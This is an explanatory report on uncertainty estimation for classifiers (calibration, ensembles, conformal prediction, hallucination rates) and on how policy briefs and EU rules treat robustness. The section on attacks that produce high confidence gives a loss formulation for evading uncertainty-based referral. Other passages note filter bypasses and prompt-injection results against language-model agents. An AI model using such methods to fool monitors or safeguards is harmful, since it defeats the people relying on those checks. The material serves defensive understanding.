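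The network's uncertainty was also usually lower for the Indian scans, although they came from unfamiliar cameras. In a random pair of one Indian and one American scan, the Indian scan had the higher uncertainty only 38% of the time. A clinic that referred every scan above a fixed level of uncertainty to a doctor would therefore probably have referred a smaller share of the Indian scans than of the American ones.

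In a second test, Band and colleagues removed grades 3 and 4 from the training data and tested the network on 3,524 scans with those grades. All of these patients were sick, so accuracy here is the share that the network detected. It was 74.4% without referral and 93.2% after the doctor took the most uncertain half. Referral may have worked better in this test because the scans came from the same American collection as the training data and differed only in the severity of the disease.

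### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In CSET's example, which also uses eye scans, eight out of ten scans that the classifier gives an 80% probability of disease should show disease. A doctor can then treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though the classifier would label both as healthy.

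To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 scans. It has 95% confidence in 600 of its answers and gets 540 of those right, or 90%. It has 70% confidence in the other 400 and gets 300 right, or 75%. The gap is five points in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. Overall, the classifier looks almost perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 84%, because its underconfidence in the second group offsets most of its overconfidence in the first.

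A classifier can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 19% of patients have the disease, a program that gives every patient a 19% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a doctor decide whom to see. For referral to work, the classifier must also tend to be less certain when it's wrong than when it's right.

### Noise and ignorance

A classifier can be uncertain because the data are noisy, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If a scan is badly blurred, even a perfect classifier might be unable to tell whether it shows disease, and more training scans would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the training set contained too few scans of a certain kind, and more data or a better model can reduce it.

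The difference shows up when several networks judge the same scan. Suppose two networks both give a blurred scan a 50% chance of disease. For a second scan, one network gives 0% and the other gives 100%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the first result suggests noise and the second suggests ignorance. Band and colleagues separate the two with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%:

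entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

This gives 1 = 1 + 0 for the blurred scan, whose uncertainty is all aleatoric, and 1 = 0 + 1 for the second scan, whose uncertainty is all epistemic. A single ordinary network gives only one prediction per scan, so there is no disagreement to measure, and its probabilities can only represent the aleatoric part. Band and colleagues used total uncertainty to decide which scans to refer, since either kind can lead to a mistake.

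The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random to anyone who doesn't track the die's exact motion but predictable in principle to someone who does. They class distribution shift as a source of epistemic uncertainty because it makes it uncertain whether the model still applies. But they warn that most methods of estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data like the training data, so the estimate may not rise when the data change.

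### Why there is no "none of the above"

A classifier turns its raw scores, z, into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one, which is why the road-sign classifier could not answer "none of these". It also discards information about how high the raw scores were. Suppose the scores for "healthy" and "diseased" are 8 and 5, which give probabilities of 95% and 5%. Scores of −2 and −5 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. If low scores for both labels mean that the picture resembles neither, the probabilities do not show it.

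Developers can add a "none of the above" label, but the classifier has to learn it from examples. CSET points out that developers seldom have data covering the huge range of things that label could include. Training also favors accuracy over calibration, so an answer with a score of 99.9% isn't necessarily more likely to be right than one with a score of 95%.

### Training on outside data

One way to improve uncertainty estimates is to show the classifier unfamiliar inputs during training. A developer of the eye classifier could do this as follows:

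1. Choose a second set of images that the classifier should not be confident about, such as damaged scans or photographs of other things.
2. For ordinary scans, use the usual loss. For the outside images, use a loss that is lowest when the classifier gives each label the same probability.
3. Train on the weighted sum of the two losses.
4. In use, refer any scan for which the probabilities are close to even.

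This can work well on test images that resemble the outside set. But CSET notes that a classifier trained to be uncertain about common kinds of image damage may still fail when a hospital uses different equipment. The developer has to guess in advance what kinds of unfamiliar input will matter.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximation

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The developers run every network on a new scan, average the probabilities, and treat disagreement as a sign that the networks haven't learned enough to classify the scan. The networks have all learned to fit the training scans, so they should agree on similar ones, but nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar ones. They can still all make the same mistake with high confidence, and training several networks takes several times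 as much computation as training one.

Bayesian inference starts from the same idea but considers every possible setting of the parameters. It gives each setting θ a weight according to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the training data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

The prediction for a new scan is the average of the predictions from all settings, using these weights. The uncertainty is high when settings that fit the training data well give different predictions for the scan. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers approximate it, and CSET notes that they then have no guarantee that the uncertainty is accurate.

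Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes little computation. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, a common way to reduce overfitting. It normally stops doing this when training ends, but with Monte Carlo dropout it continues. It runs the network several times on each new scan, with different units switched off each time, and treats the results like the predictions of an ensemble. Variational inference, another approximation, learns an average value and a spread for each parameter instead of a single number. The program then draws several sets of parameters at random and averages their predictions.

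Band and colleagues tested 12 versions of these methods, including the ordinary network, and the table compares four of them. The last two columns show the share of severe cases detected by networks trained without any.

| Method | Indian scans, none referred | Indian scans, half referred | Severe cases, none referred | Severe cases, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 93.2% |
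| Ensemble of three | 87.5% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| Variational inference | 84.1% | 92.1% | 71.5% | 86.7% |

Dropout did best on severe disease but gained little from referral on the Indian scans. Variational inference was the least accurate of the four on the Indian scans before referral, but its uncertainty estimates were much more useful there. A hospital that chose a method based on only one of these tests could therefore do badly on the other.

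Referring half of the Indian scans lowered ROC-AUC for nine of the 12 methods. Band and colleagues conclude that, for most methods, using uncertainty estimates to choose which scans to refer was no better than choosing at random. Accuracy rose for all 12 methods, which supports a milder conclusion, though one method gained only 0.4 points.

When Band and colleagues used a small amount of the new Indian data to choose settings such as the learning rate, without training on it, both accuracy and the quality of referrals improved considerably.

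### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to an existing classifier. It returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set includes the correct label with a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled scans that the classifier did not train on:

1. For each of the 99 scans, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A score near 1 means that the classifier was badly wrong.
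2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new scan, include every label whose score would be at or below the threshold. Here, that means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

If the classifier gives a new patient a 95% chance of being healthy, the set contains only "healthy". If it gives 60% to "healthy" and 40% to "diseased", the set contains both labels, and the hospital can refer the patient to a doctor.

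The guarantee comes from counting the places that the new patient's score, computed with the correct label, could take in a ranking with the other 99. If the new scan came from the same source as the others, all 100 places are equally likely. The set includes the correct label whenever the score is in one of the first 90 places, so the probability of including it is 90%. This is true however poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier will often return both labels.

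The 90% is an average over possible groups of 99 scans and over patients. A particular group may give a threshold that is slightly too high or low, so actual coverage could easily be three percentage points off. Coverage can also differ between types of patient. If 19% of patients are sick, coverage of 95% for the healthy and only 69% for the sick still averages 90%.

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that every place in the ranking is equally likely. If a new camera makes the classifier worse, the correct labels will tend to get higher scores. If 25% of them now score above 0.7, coverage falls to 75%, but the hospital sees the same kind of output as before. It could restore the guarantee by computing a new threshold from 99 labelled scans taken with the new camera, but it would first have to notice the change. CSET adds that the assumption is violated in the situations where people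 most want uncertainty estimates.

### Calibration under growing shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes as data become less familiar. They damaged CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They also tested classifiers of text and online advertising data. As the shift grew, both accuracy and uncertainty estimates got worse with every uncertainty method tested.

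One of the methods was temperature scaling, a popular way to correct overconfidence. After training, the developer divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. With a constant of 2, for example, a lead of 3 between two raw scores becomes 1.5, and confidence falls from 95% to 82%. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage to the images increased. On the advertising data, it gave worse probabilities under shift than the uncorrected model did. It also can't improve the choice of eye scans to refer, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which scans are closest to 50%.

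Ensembles held up best on most tests, and combining five networks gave most of the benefit. The advantage did not seem to come from size alone, since doubling the width of a single network did not help with moderate or severe damage. Variational inference was the best method under shift on MNIST digits, but Ovadia and colleagues struggled to make it work on larger problems, so good performance on an easy task was a poor guide to performance on harder ones.

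Later work found better results for newer models. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including retinal scans from different places and equipment. Classifiers that started from foundation models, which have already learned from very large datasets, were consistently better calibrated than those that started from scratch. Ensembles of these classifiers gave the best results overall. For single classifiers, the most effective step was to include a few unrelated pictures of textures when correcting the confidence after training. Improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data, so a developer may have to choose between the two.

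*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also found that calibration was much more stable in recent image models than in older ones, both on damaged ImageNet photographs and on some natural shifts. In one test, the newer models had a lower calibration error on the shifted images than on ordinary ones. This could happen without the models detecting the shift. A model that is 80% confident but right 88% of the time becomes perfectly calibrated if its accuracy drops to 80% and its confidence stays the same.

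Researchers are still working on training methods that preserve uncertainty. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a new method had a lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of damage to CIFAR-10 images.

### Attacks that produce high confidence

Uncertainty estimates offer little protection against an attacker who knows about them. The altered panda photograph was labelled "gibbon" with far more confidence than the original was labelled "panda", and that attack did not even aim for high confidence. An attacker who wants to avoid referral can include the uncertainty in the search, for example by minimising

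‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ) + d · u(x + δ)

The first two terms come from the Carlini-Wagner attack and serve to keep the perturbation small and produce the wrong label. In the third term, u is the system's uncertainty about the altered image, and d is the weight given to it. If the system uses an ensemble, the attacker can compute g and u from all of its networks together. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on twelve combined networks, described earlier, shows that averaging several networks does little to stop an attacker.

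In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated all ten, mostly by adapting the attack's loss function to the detector. One method, which used the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, was among the hardest to evade and forced the attacker to make larger changes to the input.

Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because an image altered to fool the classifier does not come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker could also make every scan look doubtful. The classifier would then make no mistakes of its own, but it would save no work because doctors would have to read every scan.

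### Guessing by language models

Language models raise a further difficulty because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In CSET's example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are both correct answers to a question about the capital of France. A model may split its probability between the two, so a low probability for either can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than about which city is the capital.

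A simpler test is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a wide range of topics and reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The rate varies greatly among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

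Newer models don't always guess less. When GPT-6 Astra launched in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had lowered OpenAI's guessing rate from 92% to 51%. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more than Argon but also answered more questions correctly, 58% compared with 48%. Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all the questions, compared with about 2% for Argon.

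The hallucination rate measures abstention, not calibration, and doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model answers every question in a hard set, gives each answer a 30% chance of being right, and gets 30% right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate on those questions is 100% because it never declined. A model that declined every question would be useless but have a rate of zero.

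The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers overall. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, gets 6% wrong and declines 4% has a hallucination rate of 60%. One that answers 40% correctly, gets 12% wrong and declines 48% has a rate of 20%, although it gives twice as many wrong answers. Someone choosing between them also needs to know the share of correct answers and roughly how much harm a wrong answer would do.

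## Policy briefs, standards and the EU AI Act: how robustness is explained to policymakers

Officials who buy or regulate AI systems rarely read the studies behind claims about robustness. They rely on policy briefs, reference documents from standards bodies and the wording of the law. These texts have to be simpler than the studies, and the examples in them can affect which risks officials worry about and which safeguards they pay for.

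*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) explained attacks on machine learning to American policymakers. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, published that brief and followed it with others on adversarial examples in 2021 and uncertainty estimates in 2024. NIST's 2025 taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary for attacks. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires some AI systems to be robust. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from Europe's standards bodies, describes how companies could meet Article 15's requirements on attacks.

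| Document | Main readers | Main example | What it defines | Main advice or duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn's brief, 2020 | American policymakers, especially in national security | A university building that a classifier calls a triceratops | Types of attack | Build redundancy and human oversight into the whole system |
| CSET's brief, 2024 | Policymakers without technical training | A car trained in San Francisco that meets snow in Boston | Distribution shift and calibration | Use uncertainty estimates, but don't rely on them completely |
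| NIST's taxonomy, 2025 | People who design, test and govern AI systems | None | Attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities | Plan for some prompt injections to succeed |
| Article 15 of the AI Act, 2024 | Companies that provide high-risk AI systems | None | Adversarial examples and data poisoning, in a phrase each | Reach an "appropriate" level of robustness |
| CEN-CENELEC's draft, 2026 | The same companies | Noise patterns that mislead image recognition | Adversarial examples, evasion and prompt injection | Identify the relevant attacks, then choose, test and document measures against them |

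### A triceratops and a stop sign

Lohn's main example is a photograph of Healy Hall at Georgetown University. MobileNetV2, a common image classifier, labelled it "castle" with 85.8% confidence. Lohn then used projected gradient descent to slightly change many of the pixels, and the classifier labelled the result "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence, although people could see no difference. He made many versions in one afternoon on a free online graphics chip. Each took at most 20 lines of code and about a second to run.

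The example is accurate, but it shows an attacker in ideal conditions. Lohn acknowledges that he had an exact copy of the model, and compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of the same type. He writes that the altered picture would probably still fool classifiers he had no copy of, but that getting them to label it "triceratops" would be harder. The attack was also entirely digital, so the perturbation didn't have to work after being printed, photographed or seen in different light.

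The original label, "castle", was also wrong. The classifier had no label for a university, so it had to use another one, and it assigned "castle" fairly high confidence. Lohn reasonably calls this a good guess, but could also have used the photograph to introduce mistakes that happen without an attacker.

He is less careful with the altered stop sign. He calls the attack, which makes the sign look like a 45 mph sign to an automated vehicle, "possible and easy to perform". But the evidence in 2020 came mostly from research classifiers, and when researchers later tried published attacks for hiding signs from commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed. A 2019 demonstration by the Chinese company Tencent, in which a small sticker on the road made a Tesla swerve, is better evidence for his concern. The car was commercially available, though the attackers were researchers.

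Lohn also expected attacks like the ones he described to become common. Two years later, Apruzzese and colleagues searched reported incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. Lohn warned against focusing on adversarial examples and neglecting other attacks, such as those that reveal private information. In one of these, membership inference, the attacker checks how confident a medical model is about a particular patient. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, so high confidence suggests that the patient's data were in the training set.

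### A fish and a snowy road

In its 2021 brief, CSET introduced the subject with a classifier trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably work on colour pictures, but it can't recognise a fish. The fish is an unfamiliar input, but nobody has altered it to fool the classifier, so it is a better illustration of distribution shift than of adversarial examples. More varied training data has the best record against distribution shift but has done much less against attackers, and an official who remembered only the fish might wrongly conclude that it would solve both problems.

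The 2024 brief covers uncertainty but not attackers. In its main example, a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads has never encountered snow, so it is more likely to fail in a Boston winter. The example explains distribution shift clearly and accurately, but it is an easy case because anyone planning to use the car in Boston knows it snows there. CSET acknowledges that engineers can manage a shift fairly easily if they foresee it, and that unforeseen shifts are harder. The inverted colours in some of Mount Sinai's chest X-rays would be a better example of an unforeseen shift.

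CSET's brief describes the aim as systems that "know what they don't know". The phrase is memorable but could suggest that a system examines its own knowledge, when the usual test is calibration. The brief explains calibration with numbers, so its definition is one of the few in these documents that a buyer could check a system against.

CSET is also somewhat too optimistic when it says that methods designed to estimate uncertainty succeed in most settings. Its eye-scan example comes from the study by Band and colleagues, in which most methods were no better than chance at choosing which Indian scans to refer to a doctor. The brief's warning against a false sense of confidence and its explanation that conformal prediction's guarantee fails under distribution shift fit that result better. CSET recommends deciding in advance how much uncertainty operators can accept, and training them to recognise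 when the estimates are unreliable.

### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if, for example, employers use it to choose staff or it is a safety component of certain medical devices. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires such systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It then covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

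Paragraph 4, which covers accidents, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Companies can achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, companies must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. Where appropriate, companies must take measures against data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality and adversarial examples ("inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake").

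Article 15 doesn't mention distribution shift. The recital that explains the robustness requirement, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, adds "unexpected situations" to the list of things a system should withstand. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties. The article probably covers an X-ray model that fails at a new hospital, but a company could argue that different patients are not an error, a fault or an inconsistency.

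The paragraph on attacks has a similar gap. The phrase "unauthorised third party" clearly covers someone who hides an instruction in an email, but less clearly covers a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot.

Article 15 requires companies to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the company tested for, but Article 15 does not require companies to disclose metrics for either.

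The article also gives no guidance for when its goals conflict. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained to resist attack were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers of matching design. A company could therefore improve one of the three required qualities at the expense of another, and the word "appropriate" leaves the balance to the company's judgement. Lohn explains in his brief that protecting privacy can reduce performance and that limiting the number of queries can hurt a business, but he doesn't mention that adversarial training lowers accuracy.

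### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 15. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

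Even then, many older systems will be exempt. A company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage a company from making an old system more robust, because a redesign might bring the system under all the rules for high-risk AI.

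Article 15 also won't apply directly to cars, although the altered stop sign is probably the field's best-known example. Cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery are in a group of products with their own safety laws. The EU intends to write matching requirements into those laws.

### The standards

The words "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are too vague for an engineer to know what to test, so harmonised standards supply the details. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system complies, and it is up to them to show otherwise. The Commission asked for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

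The cybersecurity standard is the most advanced of the three. CEN-CENELEC released the draft for comment in May 2026, and its catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. That date may slip. In January 2026 a draft on quality management did not get enough votes and drew 1,288 comments, although the final version was out by July.

The robustness standard is further behind. In February, a single draft covered both accuracy and robustness and was about to go to the Commission, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, the draft's number had been reassigned to a document on transparency, according to a list on Luxembourg's standards portal (Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August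 2026 as the start date for a separate robustness standard, two days after Article 15 was originally due to apply. Meanwhile, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, had published a non-binding guide to robustness that referred companies to the old joint draft.

A technical report from CEN-CENELEC (2023) sorts existing methods for measuring robustness into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Formal methods include proofs of how far an input can change without changing the output, such as the certified radius in randomised smoothing, and empirical methods include field trials. But Europe has not yet agreed on which changes a given system must withstand or what score is good enough.

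The cybersecurity draft goes some way towards this. Its clauses cover how to choose relevant attacks, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and the criteria for passing. It also warns that following the standard does not guarantee protection against all attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a company can use an alternative, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation. Whether "appropriate" becomes measurable will depend largely on how strict the passing criteria are.

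The draft's definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the law's because it requires the perturbation to be small. A spammer's obvious changes to a picture might therefore not count, though they could still count as "model evasion", which has no size limit. The draft's definition is also broader because it doesn't require anyone to have made the change on purpose, so a speck of dirt on a lens could qualify. NIST's taxonomy helps avoid this kind of confusion because a law, a contract and a test report can all take their terms from it, but it covers only attacks and doesn't set a passing score.

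### Were defenders losing?

In 2020, Lohn judged that "defenders appear to be losing" and seemed unlikely to keep pace with attackers in the near future. This was reasonable given the evidence. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they examined that year, and Lohn's comparison with Whack-a-Mole described the previous four years well.

Defences have since improved. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has reached 75%, and only 0.1% of single prompt injection attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Whack-a-Mole comparison also doesn't fit certified defences, because new attacks can't invalidate their proofs, although the proofs cover only small changes to the input.

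Lohn's longer-term prediction, that defences would keep failing against more sophisticated attackers, has held up better. New adversaries still beat every defended version of KataGo in a large share of games, and a stronger automated attacker got past Anthropic's filters in 36 of 40 coding scenarios.

The evidence is mixed on his claim that finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model. Training KataGo against known adversaries took far less computing than training the adversaries, but a new adversary that needed little computing still won most of its games when KataGo searched only a little. Defenders can apparently fix a known weakness with relatively little computing, but attackers can still succeed by finding another.

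### Relying on the rest of the system

Lohn's main advice was to assume that attackers will fool some components and to design the rest of the system to limit the harm. In his stop sign example, a car that misreads the sign can still stop because its map shows a junction, its laser detects crossing traffic or the cars around it have stopped.

Later evidence mostly supports him. Many commercial cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, which makes signs harder to hide. Similarly, an agent that has no way to send messages can't leak a user's files by email, whatever an attacker writes.

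But redundancy also increases false alarms. Suppose a car has three independent ways of noticing that it should stop, and each fails 10% of the time. All three fail together only 0.1% of the time, but if each also gives a false alarm at 1% of junctions, the car will stop unnecessarily at about 3% of them. An attacker can exploit this by causing false alarms, as the University of Florida researchers did when they projected a pattern that made a vehicle seem too close.

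The calculation also assumes that the three failures are independent. That assumption is more plausible for accidents than for attacks, since an attacker who knows about the backup can try to fool it too. Article 15 suggests redundancy in its paragraph on accidents, where the case for it is stronger. Companies that want to rely on redundancy against attackers should test the components together, against an attacker who knows about all of them.

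Human oversight, the other half of Lohn's advice, can also fail. In Austin, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

### Accidents and attacks under one law

Policymakers also have to decide whether the same rules and regulators should cover both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protecting against attacks). CSET treated adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem in 2020 and as an AI safety problem in 2021. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Lohn's passage about attacks on text systems includes a case with no sign of an attacker, in which a Twitter filter flagged a harmless tweet as COVID-19 misinformation, presumably because it contained the word "oxygen".

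One argument for regulating accidents and attacks together is that the same weakness can cause both. A vehicle can misjudge distance because of a checkerboard projected by an attacker or the stripes of an ordinary fence. Investigators may not know at first whether a failure was deliberate, so if separate agencies handled accidents and attacks, each might miss a pattern that the other could help explain. Fixes can also conflict. For example, Anthropic's filter against cyberattacks made its coding agent more vulnerable to prompt injection by passing suspicious requests to an older model.

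However, distribution shift and adversarial examples call for different evidence. Hundreds of millions of miles driven without a crash are good evidence about accidents but tell us little about what a determined attacker could do. Regulators may also want to share information about the two problems differently. Every hospital should hear quickly about a scanner that confuses a model, but publishing a working attack before there is a fix could help others copy it.

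The threat of attack also varies more between systems. Lohn gives the example of film recommendations, which few people have much reason to attack. If a regulator required adversarial training for every medical classifier, patients might get less accurate diagnoses to guard against attacks that nobody was attempting.

The EU has chosen a middle course, covering robustness and cybersecurity in one article but with separate paragraphs and separate standards. This seems sensible, since the two need different tests but one authority can still examine a failure without first deciding which kind it was. One risk is that companies may have a finished cybersecurity standard well before they have one for robustness. They also have a second way to meet the cybersecurity requirements, because a product that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as satisfying Article 15 wherever the two overlap.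 A buyer could easily mistake compliance with either the cybersecurity standard or the Cyber Resilience Act for evidence that a system will work on unfamiliar data.

### Questions to ask about a claim of robustness

Suppose a supplier tells a health ministry that its X-ray classifier is "robust". These questions would help the ministry find out what that means:

1. **What is it robust to?** A useful answer names the change, its size and the result, for example "ROC-AUC stayed above 0.80 at four hospitals that supplied no training images". High accuracy under pixel changes of 8/255 tells the ministry almost nothing about a new scanner.
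2. **How accurate is it on ordinary images, and how accurate was it before the defence?** The supplier should give both figures, for a model of the same design.
3. **Who attacked it, and what did they know?** The strongest evidence comes from outside testers who had full access, understood the defence and designed attacks for it. The ministry should also ask how many attempts they made.
4. **Who would want to attack it?** Someone committing insurance fraud might have a reason to alter a scan. If nobody plausibly does, the ministry may prefer to spend its money on testing at more hospitals.
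5. **Where did the test data come from?** A combined score for several hospitals can be high because the model recognises the hospital, so the ministry needs a separate score for each one.
6. **Does its uncertainty rise on unfamiliar images?** Good calibration at the original hospital doesn't answer this.
7. **Did the test cover the whole system?** The doctors, the backup procedures and the alarm threshold all affect what happens to a patient after the model makes a mistake.
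8. **What has changed since the test?** A software update, a new scanner or a fall in the number of sick patients can make an old result misleading, so the ministry should know who will repeat the test, and when.
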